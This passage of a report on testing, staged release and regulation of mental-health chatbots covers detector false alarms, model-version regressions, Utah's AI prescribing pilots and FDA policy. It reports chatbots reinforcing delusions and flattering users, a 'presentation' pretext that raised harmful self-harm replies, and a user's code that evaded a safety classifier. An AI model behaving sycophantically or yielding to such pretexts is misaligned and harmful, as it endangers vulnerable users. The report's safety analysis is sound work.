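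The clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged, except for 600 random ones they reviewed as a check. Among those 600, they found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but with so few cases the true success rate could be as low as 54%. The audit also did not measure whether anyone used the resources.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 would raise mostly false alarms, because so few users are in danger in any given week. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

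The detector would identify 0.92 × 1,500 = 1,380 of them and miss 120. It would also wrongly flag 15% of the other 998,500, or about 150,000 people. The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

1,380 ÷ (1,380 + 149,775) ≈ 0.9%

In the test, 92% of the layer's flags were correct. The difference comes from the mix of conversations, since about three-quarters of the synthetic ones contained risk.

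This example underrates Areias and colleagues' layer, because the 0.85 covers harm to others as well as self-harm. In the test, the layer never mistakenly labelled a conversation as self-harm, but a few hundred conversations could be too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what would happen at that rate, and what would happen with the AI judge from the Ash audit.

| Detector, applied to a million users | At-risk users missed | False flags | Flags that are correct |
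|---|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues, all risks (0.92 and 0.85) | 120 | About 150,000 | 0.9% |
| Areias and colleagues, self-harm only (0.91, assuming 0.99) | 135 | About 10,000 | 12% |
| Stamatis and colleagues' AI judge (1.00 and 0.992) | 0, but possibly up to 690 | About 8,400 | 15% |

Even in the best row, more than four flags in five are wrong. The judge did better in the audit, where six of its 11 flags in the random sample were correct, because 1% of those conversations involved suicide or self-harm. People who choose a mental-health app are more likely to be in distress than ChatGPT users in general. If 1% of a million users were at risk, about 6% of the first detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss 800 people instead of 120.

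The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI says that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at suicide, and they are probably the hardest to recognise. The calculation assumes one conversation per user per week, so daily users would generate more false alarms.

### What this means for a tool without staff

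If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 151,000 flags, the reviews would take about 12,600 hours a week, the work of roughly 315 full-time staff. Few makers of a free journal could pay for that. They could make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more people in danger.

Without staff, the flag can only trigger an automatic response, which has to be acceptable even if the flag is wrong 99 times out of 100. Gently asking what the user meant or showing a crisis line would usually be acceptable, but calling the police or locking the user out would not. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one chatbot that locks users out when it detects a safety concern. Even a crisis message can do harm if it appears too often, because people may stop reading it or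 stop being honest with the app.

The 120 people whom the detector misses would receive only the chatbot's ordinary reply. The developer therefore has to test those replies with the detector switched off, and assume that both the detector and the chatbot will miss some messages. If the tool has no staff, the developer should not promise that it will detect when someone is in danger.

A small service has far fewer flags to review. Suppose 300 students use a university's evening check-in and 1% of them are at risk in a given week. The first detector would produce about 48 flags, three of them correct, and a counsellor could review them all in an afternoon. The detector can therefore be useful in a supervised pilot even if it is nearly useless in an app with a million users and no staff.

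### Harms that develop slowly

Short tests are poor at detecting when a chatbot reinforces delusions, because each reply on its own can look like sympathy. In Steenstra and colleagues' simulation, a patient described their mind as a machine for producing pain. Character.AI's "Psychologist" accepted the metaphor and kept reasoning within it over many messages, until the patient seemed to lose touch with reality. In another transcript, it agreed with a patient's descriptions of themselves as worthless, and the simulated patient died by suicide after the session. The researchers call this co-rumination, in which two parties keep going over a problem without moving towards a solution.

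Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its protections reliable in long conversations and across separate ones. It later reported more than 95% reliability on a difficult set of long conversations. It has since added safety summaries, which carry information about risk from one conversation to the next. Areias and colleagues' layer has no such memory, so if a user expressed hopelessness on five evenings in a week, it could treat the fifth as if it were the first.

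Dependence is harder to test for because it develops in the user. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share it estimates for suicidal planning. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

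The same commentary describes a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Users preferred and trusted the flattering replies. A developer who chooses between two versions by asking testers which they like better may therefore pick the more harmful one.

Developers can measure some of this before release by running the same simulated user through many sessions and having raters score the replies at, say, the 5th, 25th and 50th messages. For delusions, raters can check whether the chatbot agrees more as the user's belief becomes more elaborate. For dependence, they can count how often it encourages contact with other people and assess how it responds when the user wants to stop. They can also compare its rate of agreement with that of human counsellors reading the same messages.

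Measuring dependence requires real volunteers and a comparison group, because simulated users cannot become lonely. In a pilot, researchers could track loneliness, friendships and use of professional care. They could also withdraw the product for a week and ask users how they managed, which would help distinguish people who miss a pleasant habit from people who can't sleep without it.

Such a pilot would still miss rare problems and any that appeared after it ended. Missing them may not matter much for a scripted breathing exercise, but they are the most serious concern with an AI companion that people talk to every night.

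### Retesting after each change

A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. A company that built its product on GPT-5 and upgraded automatically to GPT-5.1 would have ended up with a much more dangerous underlying model without changing its own code. These tests used the models directly, so a finished product with its own safeguards might have done better.

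A model can also change while keeping the same name. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about self-harm, an earlier version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 77% of the time and a later one 91%. On conversations about psychosis and mania, the figures were 27% and 92%. If a safety report identifies the model only as "GPT-5", readers can't tell which version was tested.

Developers should also retest after changing the instructions, as the ChatGPT results in the alcohol simulation show. When Szoke and colleagues revised ASTRA's instructions to cover harm to minors, its sensitivity to rude or inappropriate replies fell from 0.79 to 0.55. The 0.55 figure came from different conversations and a small number of cases, so chance may explain the drop, but the developer of a real product would need to check whether it does.

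The developer should run each scenario many times, because the same message can produce different replies. If a chatbot responds dangerously once in 50 attempts, a single run will miss the problem 98% of the time, while about 150 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer should also keep some scenarios the same, so that versions can be compared, and write new ones that nobody has used to improve the model, because a model improved using the test scenarios may pass them without becoming safer.

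### What developers report

Published studies suggest that few developers do all of this. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots from 11 countries. The most common safeguards were additional training on selected data (12 studies) and carefully written instructions (nine). Only a few studies reported formal performance tests before release, and most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. In several, users received only general advice to seek help in an emergency.

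Only two studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was for a generative chatbot. A report of "no safety incidents" from one of the others may therefore mean only that nobody checked for them. Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which made the chatbots look safer than they would be if anyone could download them from an app store.

Woebot's developers reported one of the more thorough tests. They tested its generative version with up to 42 user personas, required that it avoid clinical advice, diagnosis and offensive language, and found no violations. In the trial that followed, the researchers recorded four undesirable replies, including one that endorsed being hungover after drinking. None caused serious harm, but testing with personas had not revealed the problem.

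The review may underrate commercial products, whose makers can test thoroughly without publishing anything. A clinic or regulator considering one should ask for the list of hazards, the failed conversations and the exact version tested, because an overall pass rate can hide all three.

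## Arguments for and against releasing low-risk uses first

Testing largely misses rare and slow harms, so a developer who releases a tool early is also relying on an argument about what would happen without it. The two sides overlap more than their public statements suggest. According to the transcript of FDA's November 2025 *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, the American Psychiatric Association wants to restrict high-risk systems for now but accepts administrative tools with safeguards. The American Psychological Association sees a role for mindfulness apps and symptom trackers, though not as replacements for psychotherapy. The consumer group Public Citizen's toughest demands concerned chatbots that would treat major depression.

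### Evidence in proportion to harm

Trials take money and time, and much of their value comes from preventing harm. A trial of a low-risk use prevents little harm, so cheaper checks should be enough. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI told the FDA's advisers that labelling, education and transparency suit new digital products better than heavier regulation. He pointed out that the FDA had eased its rules for low-risk mental-health tools during the pandemic, and said this brought people support sooner without any major adverse events.

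One objection is that nobody knows the harm is small until somebody has looked for it. The pandemic policy began before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence about generative products. Hull also said that adding generative AI to a wellness product does not increase risk if the designers follow the existing guidance. Tessa's dieting advice showed how much the risk depends on whether they follow it.

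In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Public Citizen's Michael Abrams applies the same principle of proportionality to more dangerous products. He asks for randomised, well-powered studies of standalone chatbots for major depression, and wants the FDA to put them in its highest-risk class by default. His demands are compatible with a lower standard of evidence for a breathing exercise. Proportionality is a good reason to accept less rigorous evidence for low-risk tools, but developers should still have to produce some.

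### The realistic alternative

Many people who want help from an AI will get it whether or not a regulator approves. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, said in a story carried by Fortune (2025) that millions already use these tools and are "not going back". If people would otherwise use a general-purpose chatbot, a safer product could reduce harm even if it is far from perfect.

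Some evidence suggests that purpose-built products can be safer than general-purpose models. When Stamatis and colleagues tested prompts about eating disorders, Slingshot's Ash gave harmful responses 8.4% of the time, compared with 18% to 58% for the six general-purpose models. But Ash did worse than DeepSeek V3, one of those six, on substance use. Ash's rate of harmful responses about self-harm also rose from 0.4% to 10% when the prompts included the excuse "This is for a presentation."

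Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's advisers that just because people can't get therapy does not mean that anything is better than nothing. Abrams objects to filling gaps in care with substitutes and thinks the health system should first ask why people with serious diagnoses refuse standard treatment. Their objection is strongest for people who are severely ill, because a poor substitute could harm them the most.

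A more practical difficulty is that a new app's advantage over ChatGPT matters only for people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT, and the app may mostly attract people who would have talked to a friend or a counsellor. A developer can ask new users what they would have done instead, but their answers will be guesses.

Some critics of the wellness category still accept part of this argument. Isaac, Dave and Adirim (2026), in *Managing vulnerability*, report a discussion among 15 patients, clinicians, researchers and advocates. Participants called the wellness label a loophole and wanted regulators to treat mental-health chatbots as medical devices. But they expected young adults to use AI regardless, so they favoured reducing harm. They named some lower-risk uses, such as planning a difficult conversation or organising a daily routine.

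### What real use can teach

Testers cannot anticipate everything users will say. One Ash user invented a code that a clinician writing test cases would be unlikely to think of. Shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react.

People may also get worse results from a model than testers do. Isaac and colleagues describe a study by Bean and others in which language models could identify medical conditions when researchers tested the models alone. When members of the public described the same scenarios to the models in their own words, these participants identified the right condition only 34.5% of the time.

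However, a company learns little from early release unless it collects the right information. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) points out that Slingshot reported 50,000 beta users before it launched Ash, but had no randomised trial of its benefits or harms. If the company had made a random half of those users wait a month, it could have learned far more about Ash's short-term effects than any trial described so far. The knowledge gained is therefore an argument for early release only when the developer plans a comparison, gets users' consent and publishes the results.

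### The cost of waiting

Waiting for evidence can also do harm. If a tool helps, some people who would have been better off with it will suffer, or even die, during the delay. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that median waits for psychiatric services in the US range from 43 to 67 days.

This argument assumes that the tool works, but there is little direct evidence that most low-risk tools do. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that people are putting time, money and hope into products that promise more than they can deliver, and missing better options. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health-research agency, told the committee that only 4% of people who start using a digital mental-health product still use it two weeks later, so holding back an app with a million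 downloads may deprive only about 40,000 people of regular use.

Delay also does the most harm when it holds back the most effective treatments. An effective chatbot for untreated depression could save far more lives than a mood journal, but it belongs in a much higher risk tier. The harm from delay is therefore a better reason to speed up trials of promising treatments than to release mild tools without trials. Nicholas Jacobson, who built such a treatment, Therabot, still thinks the field needs "much greater caution", according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*.

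### Vulnerable people in the low-risk tier

Opponents reply that assigning a product to a risk tier by its purpose underestimates the danger, because vulnerable people will use it too. Joe Braidwood came to this view after building Yara, an AI therapy app that he and his co-founder, a clinical psychologist, shut down in November 2025 (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He thought AI could be wonderful for people with everyday stress but dangerous for those in crisis or with deep trauma, and he found no clear line between the two groups.

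Yara had filters, automated supervision and two modes, one for emotional support and one for moving people towards human help. Braidwood still doubted that its models could notice small signs building up over time. His account shows what a cautious developer feared, but it is weak evidence of actual harm, because Yara had only a few thousand users and he said nothing alarming had happened. The company had also run out of money that July, and Illinois's ban on AI therapy had made it harder to raise more.

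Supporters of early release can answer that vulnerable people also read self-help books, which nobody tests in trials before publication. This reply is fair for a fixed library of exercises but much less convincing for a generative journal, which, unlike a book, can agree with a user's delusion or talk to them for six hours.

### Rare harms at scale

A failure that affects a small share of users can still hurt many people. As OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

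Releasing a tool to more people multiplies its benefits as well as its harms. If it does more good than harm among a thousand users, it should do so among a million similar ones, so a large number of injuries does not by itself show that the release was a mistake. But a bad update can reach all of a chatbot's users on the same day, whereas a careless therapist harms only their own patients. The larger group may also differ from the smaller one, because an app store will bring in people whom a pilot would have screened out. Supporters and opponents could both accept a limit on the number of users until the developer knows more about those users.

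### Woebot and the incentive to run trials

If a company can sell a chatbot as a wellness product without a trial, it has little reason to pay for one. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) says that many AI manufacturers position their products this way to avoid FDA regulation. But it also says that patients and clinicians can trust a product more after FDA review. The incentive argument therefore depends on whether that trust earns a company enough to cover the cost of the evidence.

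Woebot Health launched its CBT chatbot in 2017. In April 2025, it told users by email that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that this was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also not explained how developers should test products based on language models. A team of nine stayed to build something new that would avoid FDA regulation.

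That last decision supports the incentive argument, but the rest of Woebot's history is less clear. The FDA did not force Woebot off the market. Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's versions for adults, adolescents and maternal health, so the company was already offering them without authorisation. It had also run trials, so the option of releasing tools as wellness products evidently had not removed every reason to collect evidence.

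Authorisation may have mattered so much to Woebot Health for financial reasons. The app was free to users, and the company had raised $123 million, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*, so it eventually needed income. Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) promised insurers help with their quality measures and total cost of care. But Karlin told the FDA's advisers that insurers had recently covered mainly FDA-cleared prescription products used alongside a clinician, and did not cover fully standalone chatbots.

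Authorisation might not have solved the problem. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for its CBT programs but filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 after failing to secure enough reimbursement, according to Fierce Biotech's *Digital diabetes app maker Better Therapeutics shutters operations, lays off staff*. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi was seeking authorisation for an AI that screens for depression, told the FDA's advisers that the process can take several years and millions of dollars, with no clear route to payment afterwards.

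Woebot's technology may also have contributed. The 2024 booklet presented the chatbot's rule-based replies as a strength, but by then anyone could have a much freer conversation with ChatGPT. Nobody has published figures showing how much each cause mattered.

Closing the wellness route would have hurt Woebot without giving it a way to recover the cost of a trial. Insurers could do more to improve the evidence by committing to pay for products that succeed in good trials.

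### Delaying effective care

An otherwise harmless tool can do damage if someone uses it in place of effective treatment. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and asks chatbots whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor. This saves her a day when the chatbot is right, but a wrong answer could delay urgent care. Isaac and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies.

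Other evidence suggests that many people use AI in addition to professional care. In a study of millions of Reddit posts, most users appeared to treat AI as a supplement to therapy (Drexel University, 2026). In KFF's poll, 41% of people who asked AI about their health said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before seeing a provider. But people who post about therapy on Reddit may be unusually interested in it, and some people who mean to see a provider never do.

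### Software for some, clinicians for others

The FDA's advisers worried that autonomous devices could deepen inequality if underserved people got chatbots while others got human care. KFF found that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 12% of White adults. Among all adults who used AI for health information, one in five gave the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason (KFF, 2026).

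Taking away the chatbot would not give any of these people a therapist, but cheap software may reduce the pressure on insurers to pay for one. Karlin said health plans might offer such tools to all their members for about a dollar per member per month. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the committee that self-guided tools generally save money, whereas products that combine software with a clinician increase spending.

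Software is cheaper than care from a clinician, so an insurer has a financial reason to offer software alone, even to people who would do better with a clinician. According to Karlin, combining the two generally produces better results for people with mild to moderate needs but typically makes no difference for those with minimal symptoms. Offering only software is therefore reasonable for someone with minimal symptoms, but it may mean worse care for someone with moderate depression.

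### Warnings and misplaced trust

Slingshot's case for early release relies heavily on Ash's disclosures. Hull said user testing had shown that website terms and conditions were insufficient, so the app repeats the important points during use. This is better than a disclaimer that users don't read, but he presented no measure of whether the reminders changed users' behaviour.

Cardiologist Thomas Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do. Isaac and colleagues doubt that a disclosure will stop a young adult in distress who has nobody else to ask. Trainum told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, so repeating a warning may not help either.

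Warnings are useful for people choosing calmly between products. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association proposed a public list to help patients and clinicians tell FDA-cleared tools from those under enforcement discretion. But for someone in a crisis, limiting what the software can say is more dependable than telling them how to interpret it.

### A comparison with invented numbers

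A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose 100,000 people use a new journal for a year. Some are high-risk, for example because they have severe depression or have recently thought about suicide. A serious harm here means a suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency, whatever its cause. All the rates below are invented.

| What the person uses | Serious harms per 1,000 lower-risk people | Serious harms per 1,000 high-risk people |
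|---|---|---|
| The new journal | 4 | 60 |
| A general-purpose chatbot, or no help | 5 | 70 |
| Professional care | 4 | 30 |

The journal is slightly better than a general-purpose chatbot for everyone, but much worse than professional care for high-risk people. Suppose 20% of users are high-risk, and 40% of each group would have seen a professional if the journal did not exist.

With the journal, the expected number of serious harms is 1,520 (80,000 × 0.004 + 20,000 × 0.06). Without it, the expected number is 368 in the lower-risk group (48,000 × 0.005 + 32,000 × 0.004) and 1,080 in the high-risk group (12,000 × 0.07 + 8,000 × 0.03), for a total of 1,448. Releasing the journal therefore causes 72 more expected serious harms.

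Other assumptions give the opposite result:

| Users who would otherwise see a professional | If 5% of users are high-risk | If 20% of users are high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 fewer harms | 104 fewer harms |
| 40% | 27 fewer harms | 72 more harms |

The product is the same in all four cases. Having more high-risk users makes release look better when few people would otherwise have seen a professional, because the journal then mostly replaces something worse, but it makes release look worse when many would have. At these rates, high-risk users as a group are worse off if more than 25% of them would otherwise have had professional care.

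The result also depends on the journal being safer than the chatbot it replaces. If high-risk people had 70 harms per 1,000 with either tool, the upper right-hand case would change from 104 fewer harms to 96 more. The calculation leaves out milder benefits, such as better sleep for thousands of people, which could justify a release even if the number of serious harms stayed the same.

### What is known about the two unknowns

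The most direct evidence on lost care comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults under 50 by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues. About 35% used AI for mental-health support at least weekly. Among the 511 weekly users who had ever seen a mental-health professional, 145 (28%) said they had gone less often since they started using AI. Those 145 were about 23% of all weekly users.

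These figures do not show that AI caused the decline. Some people may have recovered, finished therapy or lost their insurance. The sample came from a commercial panel, and the question covered any generative AI or chatbot, so the share could be quite different for a journal that encourages people to see a therapist. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 58% of adults who asked AI about their physical health went on to see a provider, a higher share than among those who asked about their mental health. But the poll does not show how many would have gone without asking AI.

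Estimates of how many users are high-risk vary even more. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, 18.2% had thought about suicide in the past year, and these people had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy AI users. The Ash audit's figure was 1% of conversations, and OpenAI's was 0.15% of weekly users. These figures measure different things, so a developer who counts only explicit statements in one week will greatly underestimate how many vulnerable people use the product over a year.

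A developer could measure both unknowns in one study by asking volunteers about their symptoms and past suicidal thoughts, then giving a random half access to the journal. If fewer people in that half than in the other half saw a professional over the following months, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much care the journal displaced.

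## Releasing in stages and moving to a higher tier

In a staged release, a developer expands a product's users, functions or autonomy step by step, and each step depends on results from the last. The developer can learn who uses the product and how it affects them from a few hundred people before offering it to a million, which limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. But the early stages are usually far too small to reveal rare harms, so people can easily overinterpret a good result.

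### The steps in order

The developer first limits who can use the product and what it can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the state's medical AI pilots, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the more harm a wrong answer could do, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the less willing the office is to test the use. For the mood journal, the developer might start with 100 adults at one clinic, leave out anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, and stop the journal from discussing medication. The results would apply only to people like those in the test.

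The next step is human review. At first, a clinician approves each of the journal's comments before the user sees it, since most people can wait until morning for a comment on their diary. Chatbot users expect immediate replies, so reviewers have to read along and step in, as Therabot's staff did. Some bad replies will reach the user before a reviewer can act.

The developer should write down the measures and stopping rules before anyone signs up, because a company with paying users will be tempted to explain away a bad result. According to the FDA, its advisers wanted manufacturers to track changes in a model's performance, signs of overuse, and reports of harm from both patients and clinicians.

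A plan for the journal might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Users | Human review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 screened adults at one clinic | A clinician approves every comment before the user sees it | The clinician corrects fewer than 2% of comments, and the journal misses no suicidal entry |
| 2 | 500 adults at several clinics | A clinician reads every comment within a day | The same limits, and users see professionals as often as a comparison group does |
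| 3 | 5,000 adults who download the app | A clinician reads flagged entries and a random tenth of the rest | No unexplained rise in crises over a year |
| 4 | Any adult | A clinician reads a smaller random sample and every complaint | None, but the stopping rules still apply |

If each user writes one entry a day and a clinician needs a minute to check it, the second stage takes about 58 hours of reading a week. The third stage has ten times as many users, but the clinician reads only a tenth of the unflagged entries, so it takes about the same time, plus the time needed for flagged entries. But faults take longer to find. If the journal gives one dangerous reply a week without flagging the entry, the clinician has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it each week, so the fault could easily last for months.

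Some events should stop the release at once, such as a comment that encourages self-harm. A suicide attempt by a user is harder to interpret, because some attempts would happen without the journal. If 0.5% of similar people attempt suicide each year, the developer should expect about six attempts among 5,000 users in three months.

A reasonable rule is to investigate every suicide attempt and end the release if there are 12 or more in three months, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Ending it after the first attempt would rule out almost any large product. The rule is still weak, because if the journal doubled the rate of attempts, the total would reach 12 only about 60% of the time. The developer also has to contact people who stopped using the journal, since those who came to harm may be among them.

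Results should decide when a product moves to the next stage. In Utah, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, however long its pilot has run. A product also has to be able to move back a stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns the pilot to full physician review. This safeguard works only if the company still has enough physicians available to do the reviews.

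### The rule of three

If nobody in a stage comes to serious harm, the developer can still work out how high the true rate might be. Suppose each user has a probability *p* of serious harm during the stage. The chance that all *n* users escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

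Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Users with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate | People harmed at that rate in a release to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

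These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a developer needs 30,000 users with no cases, and few pilots will be that large.

The calculation also makes generous assumptions. It covers only the period in which the developer followed users, so a four-week follow-up can't detect a dependence that takes six months to develop. It assumes that the developer would have heard about every serious harm. If the developer can trace only half of the users, *n* is half as large. It also assumes that later users will resemble the early ones, but they may differ from 500 screened clinic patients.

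If a clinician approved every comment that 100 people saw, those people's safety is evidence about the journal and the clinician together. The count of users for the journal alone should therefore start from zero when the clinician stops approving comments, and restart after any update that could affect safety.

Small stages are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 50, a group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected person. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is less than 10%. Small stages can also measure errors that a clinician caught in time, which are far more common than serious harms. If a clinician has to correct eight of the journal's first 200 comments, that 4% error rate is useful to know even if every user is well.

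### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has some of the clearest recent examples of staged release in medicine. Separately from its law on mental-health chatbots, the state can waive particular rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time while it collects data. At least two of its pilots cover psychiatric drugs. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and the list in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) includes antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs. It had not begun as of 2 December, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company planned to start by the end of the year.

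In both pilots, the AI can only renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI also cannot renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs such as benzodiazepines, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

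Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing initial prescriptions, though only for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI chooses from approved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The pilot runs until October 2027.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every prescription afterwards | Later review |
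|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | A stage of 500 patients, with daily reviews | A sample each week |

The state's description of pilots like Nolla's differs in some details. Under that description, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and reviews become weekly and then monthly. A developer copying the design should settle such details in the signed agreement.

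Even if none of Nolla's 500 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be 0.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for an acne cream because doctors have used the approved drugs for years and already know their main dangers. Antidepressants also have a long record, but a new therapy chatbot has none, so a pilot of the same size would leave much more uncertainty about its safety.

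#### Results from one group of patients

Utah changed Doctronic's terms during the pilot. Originally, all the medicines would have moved to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 by itself, and the state still has to approve the move. This is better because 250 correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets are poor evidence about antidepressants. Mental-health developers should likewise count the most important groups of users separately, because a journaling app might work well for 480 mildly stressed users but badly for 20 who are depressed.

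#### What agreement can hide

Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests, so it can pass with up to four disagreements. If 1% of the patients, two or three people, had become suicidal since their last appointment, the AI could miss all of them and still reach at least 98.8% agreement.

For Nolla's type of pilot, the state deals with this by also requiring that the AI miss no "hard stops", the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. That rule is stronger, but its strength depends on how many such cases occur. If only five patients meet a stopping condition and the AI catches all five, it could still miss 45% of such cases in the long run. The developer should therefore add test cases to the pilot, with actors or simulated patients who hint at suicide.

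Agreement is also an imperfect measure because physicians make mistakes and disagree with one another. A tired reviewer who approves everything would give the AI a perfect score. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to publish how often their AI disagrees with reviewers and compare it with how often two human reviewers disagree. An AI that disagrees with physicians on 4% of cases is doing well if two physicians disagree with each other on 5%, but not if they disagree on only 0.5%.

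Agreement is a suitable measure for a renewal, where the AI can only approve, refuse or hand over the request. A chatbot can comfort a grieving user in many acceptable ways, so it is unclear what agreement would mean. Its reviewers could instead record whether they would have stopped each reply.

#### The medical board's objection

Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot because they feared the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

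The answer was a good reason not to stop the first phase. But the board feared the later phases, in which prescriptions go out before a physician sees them, and the answer was less reassuring about those. Utah has since met regularly with a working group of the board to discuss new pilots. Involving the critics earlier would have given them a chance to influence the stopping rules before patients enrolled.

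After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no strong evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but a company could then expand a product that does no harm but doesn't help. Developers of mental-health tools should measure benefit from the first stage, because the time users lose to an ineffective product is itself a harm.

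Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescription refills, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company relying on that signal has less protection than one with FDA authorisation, because the agency could change its position.

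### Temporary permission from national regulators

On 14 April 2020, the FDA stopped enforcing many of its rules for psychiatric software so that people could get help while staying at home. Companies no longer had to submit new products for review, register them, or report corrections and withdrawals, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Therapeutic Devices for Psychiatric Disorders* (2020). Nor did they need the clinical data that the FDA normally requires for computerised behavioural therapy. The policy covered treatments for major depression, OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder, among others, but excluded conditions that may need urgent care, such as suicidality.

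Companies still had to test their software, analyse its hazards and protect it against cyberattacks. Covington explained at the time that they also had to advise users to contact a physician first, and users had to acknowledge this advice before starting. Users could acknowledge it by tapping a button, without contacting a physician.

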